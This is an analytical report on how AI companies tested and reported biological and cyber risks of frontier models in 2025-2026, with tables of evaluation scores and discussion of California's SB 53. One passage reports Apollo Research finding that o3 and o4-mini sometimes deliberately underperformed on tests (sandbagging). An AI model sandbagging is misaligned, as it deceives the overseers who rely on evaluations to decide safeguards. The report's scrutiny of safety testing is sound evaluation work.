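Within days of the Gemini release, the newsletter Transformer called it "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" in *Google breaks its promises*. The largest protest came on August 29, when about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI UK organized the letter.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) rejects the defense that the model was "experimental" and argues that a model anyone on the internet can use is "deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked Google to adopt that definition, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and other outside parties test each model, and when. The letter is a little unfair to Google because it mentions only a "minimal" model card, although Google had since added 17 pages of evaluations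 and, in late June, a longer technical report.

The lawmakers' complaint about outside testing was better supported. Google declined for months to say whether the British institute had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after the March release. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) includes a statement from Google, which said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks".

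xAI and Meta had published less than Google, but Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that his group chose Google because the company's AI division is based in London. Google has published its later cards promptly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to November 18, 2025, the day the model came out.

### Why a missing verdict is different from a weak one

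Outsiders can dispute a weak verdict if the developer publishes it. OpenAI published enough about o1-preview for Luca Righetti to challenge the company's reasoning test by test. Publishing results also lets outsiders find poor testing. After Meta published the results of an earlier set of hacking tests, other researchers reran the tests with better tools and raised the score on one part from 5 to 100 percent.

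When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model and found it harmless, found a danger and released the model anyway, tested badly, or did not test at all. Marks made this point about Grok 4, wondering which tests xAI had run, "whether they were done properly", and whether the results called for more safeguards.

A company that publishes nothing may still have worrying findings. In 2025, the three documents published after their models' release each contained unwelcome news: OpenAI's first Medium rating for hacking, Google's first cyber alert, and Grok 4's biology scores. These cases don't show that the companies delayed because of the findings, since strong models tend to produce both worrying results and rushed launches. But in all three, people used the model for weeks without knowing about a finding that its developer considered important enough to report.

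Outside testing can only partly make up for a missing verdict. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, says on its page for the model that its own safety tests found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered. SecureBio tests new models on its virology questions. But outsiders usually get only the released version of a closed model, whose refusals can hide its capabilities. They also rarely have the money for trials with human participants, and they cannot find out what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

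Without a published verdict, the public cannot distinguish a company that assessed its model very well in private from one that did not assess it at all. Publishing a verdict does not in itself make a model safer.

### What the law now requires

California made part of the earlier promises law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million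 per violation.

SB 53 would have changed several of the 2025 cases. Google could not have published its results a month late unless it had persuaded a court that the March release was not a deployment. The law does exempt releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google could have argued that its release was "experimental", but that would be hard to argue for a release to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 just because it had a better model. Whether the law covered GPT-4.1 would have depended on how much computing power went into training it, which OpenAI has not disclosed. DeepSeek's R1 took far less computing power than the law's minimum, so the law probably would not have covered it.

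SB 53 does not specify where companies must set their thresholds or how good their tests must be. A company could comply with a report as short on detail as the ones critics complained about, as long as the report matched the company's own framework and was not misleading.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

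The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and then a report on each model when they put it on the market. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore not see a developer's verdict, but the AI Office can check whether the developer tested against a threshold. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026.

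xAI, which had published the least, rewrote its framework at the end of 2025 to comply with SB 53. The June version (xAI, 2026) also follows the safety chapter of the European code.

The best-known challenge to a 2026 release under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI did publish a verdict, treating the model as High for cybersecurity. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that its framework requires at that level against misbehavior by the model itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model can also work independently for long periods. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the meaning of OpenAI's voluntary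 policy had become a legal question.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) ties the subpoena to a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models were involved. It adds that Bonta is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Neither the subpoena nor the Midas Project's complaint is about a late or missing safety report.

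## Did the published test results support the verdicts?

Reviewers who compared several companies' reports in 2025 found that the published results did little to justify the biological verdicts. The hacking verdicts had better support. In June, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Lab Watch that the reports "mostly don't support the companies' claims". The same month, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight companies for Epoch AI. In October, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti scored three reports against a checklist in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

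These reviewers judged how well the companies argued for their verdicts, and a poorly argued verdict can still be true. Righetti also gave Ho and Berg feedback on their article, so the reviewers' agreement is slightly weaker evidence than if they had worked entirely independently.

### What the reports left out

The checklist, STREAM, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. McCaslin, Righetti and others proposed it in 2025 after consulting people in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but only about 23 apply to a typical test because some are alternatives for different kinds of test. A report meets them by stating, for example, how many questions a test has, who marked the answers, which version of the model took it, how well experts do on it, and what score would be worrying.

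Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For most tests, two of them separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but only one did this for Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for objections.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
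|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on making a threat | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and hazardous knowledge, its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one, so the companies could have improved their reports a good deal by copying each other. Google gave margins of error for its virology scores but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the model's best performance, or a description of what result would have led the company to a different conclusion.

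This checklist scores only how well a company described its test, so even a useless test could score high. It also leaves out expert probing and trials with human participants, so Anthropic got no credit for its planning trial, the most direct evidence any of the three companies had. On the other hand, Reed and his colleagues chose these reports for being among the most detailed available.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in a broader sample. They scored 20 evaluation reports from companies and outside testers on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. The reports scored highest for acknowledging limitations (1.30) and describing what the testers had examined (1.25), and lowest for describing what access the testers had to the model (0.35) and who chose and paid the testers (0.15). OpenAI's o3-mini card scored 0.89, and the American and British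 institutes' report on o1 scored 1.25.

Evaluators can describe their access to a model in a few lines, as SecureBio did in its 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release versions for a week in April, with biological content filtering turned off. Readers need to know whether filtering was on because a low score is much weaker evidence of low capability if a filter was blocking the answers.

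### Results that would have changed a verdict

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why high scores were compatible with safety, or what scores would have changed their minds. The complaint fits OpenAI's and Google's biological verdicts. OpenAI published human experts' scores next to o3's but never stated which of them o3 would have to beat to count as High. Google did not attach a number to its phrase "consistently or completely".

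OpenAI had passing scores internally, because its framework requires them to be set in advance for the automated tests. o3 may have missed scores that OpenAI had set above the level of most individual experts, or it may have reached some of them and the Safety Advisory Group relied on something else. OpenAI could have said which of these very different grounds applied without describing any test questions.

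Google did make this kind of argument elsewhere in its card. Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could automate AI research by giving it five research-engineering tasks, on which it averaged roughly 10 to 30 percent of expert performance. It reasoned that a model so far behind the experts probably could not take over much of their work. Because Google published this reasoning, outsiders could see which results would undermine it and object if one appeared. According to Stein-Perlman, Google first reported an average score of about 0.15, where 1 represents a good human solution. It then recalculated to credit the model for repeated attempts, which raised the average to 0.73 in the updated card. Google changed neither its description of the model's performance nor its verdict.

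This complaint applies less to Anthropic, which published a cutoff for nearly every biological test. Stein-Perlman replied that the company mostly did not explain what the cutoffs meant or which tests had determined its verdict. Reed and his colleagues also wanted to know how the separate results combined. A company that sets a cutoff for each of six tests must still decide what to do if a model crosses only three.

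Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 together with the stronger Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and gave only Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Opus 4. But a model weaker than a possibly dangerous one can still be dangerous. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as finding that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", so these errors alone cannot explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently.

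One reader of Stein-Perlman's review defended Anthropic's very high lines. The reader argued that models do better on tests than at real work, because tests do not require them to keep track of a long project or learn as they go, and that a sensible line has to allow for this. This is a good reason to set a line high. But the reader also accepted that current tests are "basically worthless" as measures of ability, and if so, a score below the line would not support a verdict of "below" either.

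The companies generally defend their verdicts by saying that they weigh all the evidence together. OpenAI's framework calls for a "holistic judgment" that takes into account how sound each test was. Such a judgment is hard to write down in advance, and a rigid rule could force a company to act on a test known to be flawed. Stein-Perlman thought that explaining what would change a verdict "should be easy". Reed and his colleagues were more sympathetic and suggested that companies publish a set of results that would signal higher risk than expected, without promising to be bound by it. This proposal seems better because a company could still overrule its tests, but readers would know when it had done so and could ask why.

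### Comparisons with people

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody could tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the virology comparison favors the model because the human experts answered in a harder format. All the human scores came from research that was already public, so Google could not have left them out for security reasons.

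OpenAI did give human scores, but Stein-Perlman overstated his case when he wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of its four biological tests. The claim is true of virology troubleshooting. It is also true of the tacit-knowledge test if o3 is compared with individual experts, since it beat at least four-fifths of them, but OpenAI also reported that no version reached the experts' consensus score. On open-ended ProtocolQA, only the version of o3 that could browse and did not refuse matched the median scientist. Stein-Perlman did not discuss the two consensus scores, which were the best published support for OpenAI's verdict. That support was weak because the threshold was about novices.

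The format of a test can also hide progress. On virology troubleshooting, OpenAI had the models choose a single answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59 percent, which would suggest to a reader of the card that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. When SecureBio tested the same two models in its own, harder format, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. Reed and his colleagues suspect that both models had reached the highest score the easier format allowed. OpenAI published its card before SecureBio recommended the harder format, but it could still have warned that its own version was easier. It did explain clearly how it had changed ProtocolQA.

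### The hacking scores

Stein-Perlman's review was less critical of Google on hacking. He conceded that Google's reported scores were "low enough to suggest" that its models lacked dangerous abilities, although Google had not published its thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges on Google's key-skills benchmark. He had been more skeptical a little earlier, when he expected the model to do much better with improved supporting software. Google later reported a score of 6 for its 2.5 models, so there was some room for improvement, but not enough to change the overall assessment.

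He mistakenly cited deep research's 70 percent on professional-level challenges as its score without internet access. OpenAI had reported 70 percent with browsing, which let the model find published solutions, and 47 percent without it. His broader point still holds, because OpenAI never said what score would have been too high. But o3 failed to get through a weakly defended network even when OpenAI gave it a plan, which is solid evidence that it could not carry out whole attacks by itself.

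Anthropic's hacking results for Claude Opus 4 were harder to interpret. Anthropic had described two kinds of test, network challenges and simulated networks, as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of four. For the simulated networks, Anthropic gave no score and reported only "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already got through two of the three.

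Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' scores were too low across the board because of weak elicitation. Testers sometimes deny a model important tools, or record a failure when it gives up early or formats an answer wrongly, and real users can fix such problems. One reader agreed, reporting that Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown flaws in software and that testers who could not get it to do so lacked skill. Most of the evidence concerns hacking and AI research, so how far the criticism applies to biology is less certain. In Stein-Perlman's most striking example, other researchers raised the score on one of Meta's tests from 5 to 100 percent. He accepted Meta's conclusion that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's elicitation was too poor for its tests to support that conclusion.

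### What the biology tests could not measure

Four of the eight companies that Ho and Berg examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had run biological tests. The other four most often used sets of short questions that a computer can mark. These made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google's. They cost little to run, and they are almost the only tests that allow comparisons between companies.

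The tests also become outdated quickly. On most of the public biology tests that Ho and Berg plotted, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by 2025. Ho and Berg considered two of the three tests that companies used most, LAB-Bench and the test of hazardous knowledge, saturated, but thought the third, the virology test, was still useful. Anthropic had described the virology test as saturated because Claude Opus 4 had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8 percent.

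Both can be right because they use the test for different purposes. The virology test was useful for tracking progress because models could still improve on it a lot. But a company trying to show that its model is not dangerous needs a test the model fails, and a model that outscores virologists in their own specialties has not failed this one.

People who doubt that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon usually point to obstacles that written tests don't cover. One is hands-on skill, the manual part of tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Another is infrastructure, because a virology laboratory is expensive to set up and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg took these objections seriously but thought people could exaggerate them. Virologists who discuss the risks do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, not all tacit knowledge is manual,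 and quite a lot of people may already have access to laboratories.

These obstacles are the best reason to think that the verdicts were correct. But the companies had not measured them, so the test scores don't support a verdict that depends on them. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests neither showed that models could enable amateurs nor ruled it out, so they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections.

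The same reasoning casts some doubt on OpenAI's verdict on o4-mini. Ho and Berg described the model as broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, and they considered the two companies' biological thresholds fairly similar. Yet OpenAI judged o4-mini to be below its threshold in April 2025, and in May Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its own. The models may have differed in biological ability, since general ability is only a rough guide to it. The rules also differed, because only Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Neither company had run the other's private tests, so nobody could check whether the models or the rules explained the different verdicts.

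### Tests that a model would have to pass to cause alarm

Righetti had foreseen this problem in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1-preview and he criticized its tests. He argued that failing the existing tests meant a model was probably safe, but passing them did not clearly show that it was dangerous. Each time models passed, someone could name another skill that a weapon-maker would need, and the testers would write a harder test. He cited FutureHouse's troubleshooting questions as a test on which models still did much worse than scientists. Weeks later, o1-preview matched experts on the multiple-choice version.

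He worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions. Roughly this happened in biology in the spring of 2025, although OpenAI and Anthropic did add safeguards.

His remedy was to start from the other end and design a test so demanding that almost everyone would accept a pass as proof of danger. He sketched one:

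1. Recruit people with no expertise and randomly give half of them an AI mentor, while the other half can use only the internet.
2. Give each person $50,000 and access to a secure laboratory that resembles one somebody might set up in a garage.
3. Ask them to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the method, buying the equipment and learning the techniques.
4. Allow about three months, and pay a large reward for success.

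An expert would supervise and step in before anything harmful happened, and a trusted team working with law enforcement could handle the most sensitive steps separately. If participants with AI mentors succeeded much more often than those without, nobody could dismiss the result by saying that laboratory work is hard, because the participants would have done that work.

Such a trial would be expensive. If 5 percent of people succeeded without AI and 15 percent succeeded with it, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At $50,000 per person, the participants' budgets alone would come to $14 million, and a developer that releases a model every few months could not repeat the trial each time. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory studies at regular intervals instead, perhaps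 every six months. Between studies, a company could use cheap tests to check whether a new model was far more capable than the last one studied in the laboratory.

Even a trial this large would be open to dispute. Righetti himself asked who should count as a non-expert, which virus to choose, and whether a success rate of 5 percent would be alarming enough or whether it would take 50 percent. If most people succeeded without AI, that would be alarming, but AI would not be the cause. Ho and Berg added that a laboratory trial could exaggerate the danger by giving people equipment that a real attacker would have to acquire, or understate it because paid volunteers are less determined than terrorists.

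Even with a harder test, the verdict would still depend on judgment. A harder test would help mainly if companies decided in advance what a pass would mean. OpenAI once tried this on a small scale by treating a score of at least 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, though it admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary. An arbitrary number chosen beforehand still has an advantage over a carefully reasoned one chosen after the results, because the company cannot adjust it to suit the model.

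### What the companies kept to themselves

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a full account of how testers got around a model's refusals, which could help attackers do the same. OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. The reviewers accepted redaction in principle. Where a sample question would be risky to publish, Reed and colleagues recommended removing the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI had done in 2024.

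But companies also left out many details that could not have helped an attacker, such as the highest possible score on Anthropic's planning trial. Ho and Berg noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result means extra work and delay.

The companies can point out that governments saw more evidence than the public did. OpenAI gave the American and British institutes early access to o3 and o4-mini, and also gave the British institute an early version of the safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that outside testers had assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro for CBRN risks, but it reported only its own results. These checks make it less likely that a company missed something obvious. The public can learn little from them, however, because a government can test a model without endorsing the company's verdict, and OpenAI's card did not include either institute's conclusions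 about o3.

As a compromise, Reed and his colleagues suggested that a company could show the sensitive details to an independent reviewer, who would then state publicly whether the testing was sound. Their checklist already gives credit for this. The company would not have to publish dangerous information, and readers could rely on a reviewer who has less to gain than the developer from a particular answer.

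Stein-Perlman suggested that the tests might not really matter, because he did not expect their results to affect companies' decisions much. Anthropic's decision about its next model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly supports this view, since the company chose to add stronger protections as a precaution, whether or not the tests called for them. But when a company has not taken that precaution, a verdict that its model is below the threshold allows it to release the model without the stronger safeguards.

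### What "lower bound" implies

OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", because other people might get more out of the model with better prompts, further training, longer runs or different software. This is almost certainly true, and it makes it harder to conclude from the evaluations that the model is below a threshold.

A test score shows the least a model can do, since better methods might raise it. A verdict of "below the threshold" is therefore justified only if the measured score, plus the most that better methods could plausibly add, is less than the score that would count as dangerous. OpenAI published the measured scores for its biological tests, at least roughly, but not how much better methods could add or what score would count as dangerous.

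If the threshold for High had been the experts' consensus score of 80 percent on the tacit-knowledge test, a model that scored 70 percent would have been judged below it. That verdict would hold only if nobody could raise the score by 10 points. In OpenAI's own tests, browsing alone raised the score of the released version of o3 by 7 points. OpenAI's published margins of error cover only chance variation between attempts, not what an attacker with better tools could achieve.

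OpenAI could answer that its tests are easier than the real task, so even a model that reached the line might be unable to help someone make a weapon. Rule-out tests usually rely on this second margin, and a large one could make up for an uncertain first margin. For hacking, the second margin was visible, because o3 could not get through a small network with an unprotected server, which is much easier than breaking into a reasonably hardened company. For biology, o3 already outscored most individual experts on some of the tests, so the verdict depended almost entirely on how much harder it is to make a weapon than to answer questions about one, a difference OpenAI did not estimate.

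OpenAI's framework calls for an upper bound in one situation, when a model deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI must then either find a way around the problem or use "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. According to OpenAI's summary, Apollo Research, a private testing organization, found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sandbagged when given a goal that sandbagging would serve. METR noticed no deliberate sandbagging by o3, but warned that it might have missed it. These findings do not show that o3 held back on its biology tests, where it had no such goal. For the much more common case in which testers haven't found the best way to use a model, OpenAI says only that it takes the uncertainty into account and will reassess its evaluations as methods improve.

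Of the three companies, Google came closest to stating an allowance for *g*, through its alert thresholds. Google intended the gap between the alert and critical levels to cover progress between rounds of testing, but a wide gap would also allow for some weak elicitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the biological alert threshold, so in principle Google had some room for error. Google never published the size of the gap, so nobody outside the company could tell how much.

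## When did companies stop saying that their models were below the line?

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped saying that its strongest model was below the threshold for biological weapons risk. OpenAI followed in July, and made the same change for hacking in February 2026. In these first cases, each company wrote that it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and that it was adding the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Neither concluded that its model had actually reached it.

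OpenAI reversed the burden of proof in 2025. When it released o3 in April, biological tests did not settle whether the model had reached the High threshold, and OpenAI judged it to be below. Three months later, OpenAI treated a new model with similar scores as High.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, placing Opus 4 under ASL-3 and keeping Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Its *System Card* (2025) reports the results of nearly the same biological tests on both models.

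| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of up to 2.8 times is acceptable, and 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Expert probing | No number, only the experts' judgment | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Long-form virology, first task | Below 50 percent rules out ASL-3, above 80 percent indicates it | 83 percent | 55 percent |
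| Long-form virology, second task | The same | 72 percent | 63.5 percent |
| Virology troubleshooting | The experts' average, 22.1 percent | Above | Above |
| Knowledge questions | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A design that both works and escapes screening | Not achieved | Not achieved |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | At or above human level on all four | Reached on three | Close to human level |

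Opus 4 crossed only one threshold that Sonnet 4 did not, on the first virology task. Both models beat the experts at virology troubleshooting, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The knowledge questions did not distinguish between the models.

In the planning trial, people scored an average of 25 percent with the internet alone, 42 percent with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was still within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, which went up to 2.8. In February, Anthropic had counted a result in that range as evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold, but it decided that Opus 4's result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

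That was a sensible way to read a small trial. If each group had nine people and the published margins are standard deviations, a rough 95 percent range for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 times for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 times for Sonnet 4, so only Sonnet 4's range is entirely below the line. The marking scheme added more uncertainty. Deloitte had updated it since February, and under the new version Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53 times, a change twice as large as the gap between Opus 4's result and the line.

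Anthropic's evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold was weaker than the company suggested. The model scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, so neither result ruled out the danger. Anthropic pointed out that the model scored below 80 percent, the line above which a score indicates that a model needs ASL-3, but scoring below that line does not show that a model is safe. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its report on the new safeguards that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably less capable than the released one.

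The best support came from Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Several outside testers thought Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was smaller in hacking, where Anthropic still had no formal threshold. Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25.

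### Safeguards before results

Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards to its next and most advanced model, Opus 4, regardless of these results. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic was still testing whether the model needed ASL-3 and wrote that it might go back to ASL-2. It explained that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, which is a reason to apply safeguards early.

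Anthropic also lost little by conceding that Opus 4 might need the safeguards, because it had already built them. The same concession about Sonnet 4 would have meant running the filters, and dealing with their mistakes, on a second model. The verdict on Sonnet 4 therefore had practical consequences, and of the two verdicts, it was the one that the virology results did not support.

### ChatGPT agent

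In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High for biological and chemical risk.

OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acted because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and this one was slightly better. It reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together move a model across the threshold.

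Most of the scores had barely changed since April. The table compares o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in August.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | No higher than earlier models | 41 percent, against 42 for o3 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Above o3, below the median scientist | Below ChatGPT agent |
| Tacit knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, below the consensus | The same, and below o3 |
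| World-Class Biology, SecureBio's hardest questions | 4 of 10 selected questions, against 1.5 for o3 | 48 percent of the full set, against 44 for o3 |

ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage was finding and combining information from scattered sources. SecureBio's staff thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. However, their comparison on ten questions exaggerates the difference, because they chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

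In April, one version of o3 scored 43 percent on ProtocolQA, roughly matching the median scientist's 42 percent. OpenAI later did more to remove the effect of answers found online, and that version's score fell below 42 percent. The April judgment that o3 was below the threshold therefore looks slightly better supported.

Seven biosecurity specialists spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but it did less well at carrying out tasks. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model's mistakes could set back even a somewhat experienced person by months. These judgments were not much more alarming than what experts had told OpenAI about deep research in February, when it rated that model Medium.

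OpenAI also ran an experiment with novices, which its published case for o3 had lacked. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. For one biological agent, average scores were 51 percent with the model and 45 percent without it. For the other, they were 37 percent with the model and 38 percent without it. OpenAI concluded that the model did not have a large effect.

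This experiment could not show whether the model had reached High, because the novices used the product with its safeguards in place. To test that, OpenAI would have had to give them the helpful-only version.

The scores, then, explain little of why OpenAI reached different verdicts on o3 and ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's argument about small steps is sound, but it could have made the same argument in April. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing High without definitive evidence.

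### GPT-5 and the old biological tests

OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High, but for a different reason. It described the model as still "on the cusp" of the threshold, the phrase it had used for o3, and wrote that it was applying the safeguards mainly to ensure "organizational readiness" for more capable updates. SecureBio found the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 broadly similar in ability, with GPT-5 scoring 0.825 and o3 scoring 0.830 on a long virology design task. Within four months, OpenAI had thus treated o3 as below High and GPT-5 as High, although their dangerous abilities were about the same.

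With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a biological test and published an "indicative threshold" of 36.4 percent, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. To make the test, scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, altered them so that they could not be found online, and added realistic mistakes for the model to diagnose. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, scored 40 percent with refusals counted as correct. Counted that way, it was also the first model to exceed the experts' consensus score on the tacit-knowledge test. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) confirms that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, so that they do not hide its ability.

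But these newer models still failed open-ended ProtocolQA, which had been the best evidence that o3-mini was below High. As late as February 2026, every model OpenAI compared on it scored below the median scientist. By then, OpenAI was treating such models as High despite their failing scores.

### Hacking: from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI kept judging its models to be below High in cybersecurity for another half year. In August 2025, GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on hacking challenges and could not get through any of five simulated networks unaided. A smaller version, GPT-5-thinking-mini, did better. It solved the simple two-machine scenario in 2 of 30 attempts and, when given a rough plan, became the first model to get through the retailer's network.

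The decisive models came from Codex, OpenAI's line of programming models. In February 2026, OpenAI compared three Codex models on 15 simulated networks and counted a network as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Release | Networks solved | Cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 9 of 15 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Late 2025 | 8 of 15 | Below High |
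| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got through the retailer's network, the test on which OpenAI had based much of its case for o3. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gave other reasons for keeping the model below High. OpenAI noted that its simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack. It also argued that severe cyberattacks required the ability to find advanced flaws, automate a whole attack, and work consistently. The company said the model lacked consistency, and that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a pattern, would rule out large-scale attacks.

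OpenAI's definition of High is about scaling up attacks. An attacker with many poorly monitored targets needs only a few successes, so occasional failure is an odd reason to rate a model below High. Outside tests gave that rating better support. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, found that the model solved none of six hard challenges and was no better than GPT-5, though the testers had little time to experiment with the feature that lets it work on very long tasks.

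OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating in November, but it also asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. OpenAI said it expected models to cross the threshold soon. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI repeated the argument about consistency almost word for word. Irregular reported that, counting only medium and hard challenges, this model succeeded in 79 percent of its attempts at simulated network attacks and 80 percent of its attempts at finding and exploiting flaws. The model failed every challenge in a separate set testing planning across many stages.

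GPT-5.3-Codex came out on February 5, 2026, as the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. According to OpenAI, it was also the first to reach the required score on all three of the company's main tests:

- **Professional-level challenges:** it matched GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **CVE-Bench, a public test of known flaws in web applications:** it succeeded 90 percent of the time, against 87 percent. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency.
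- **Simulated networks:** it solved 12, against 8.

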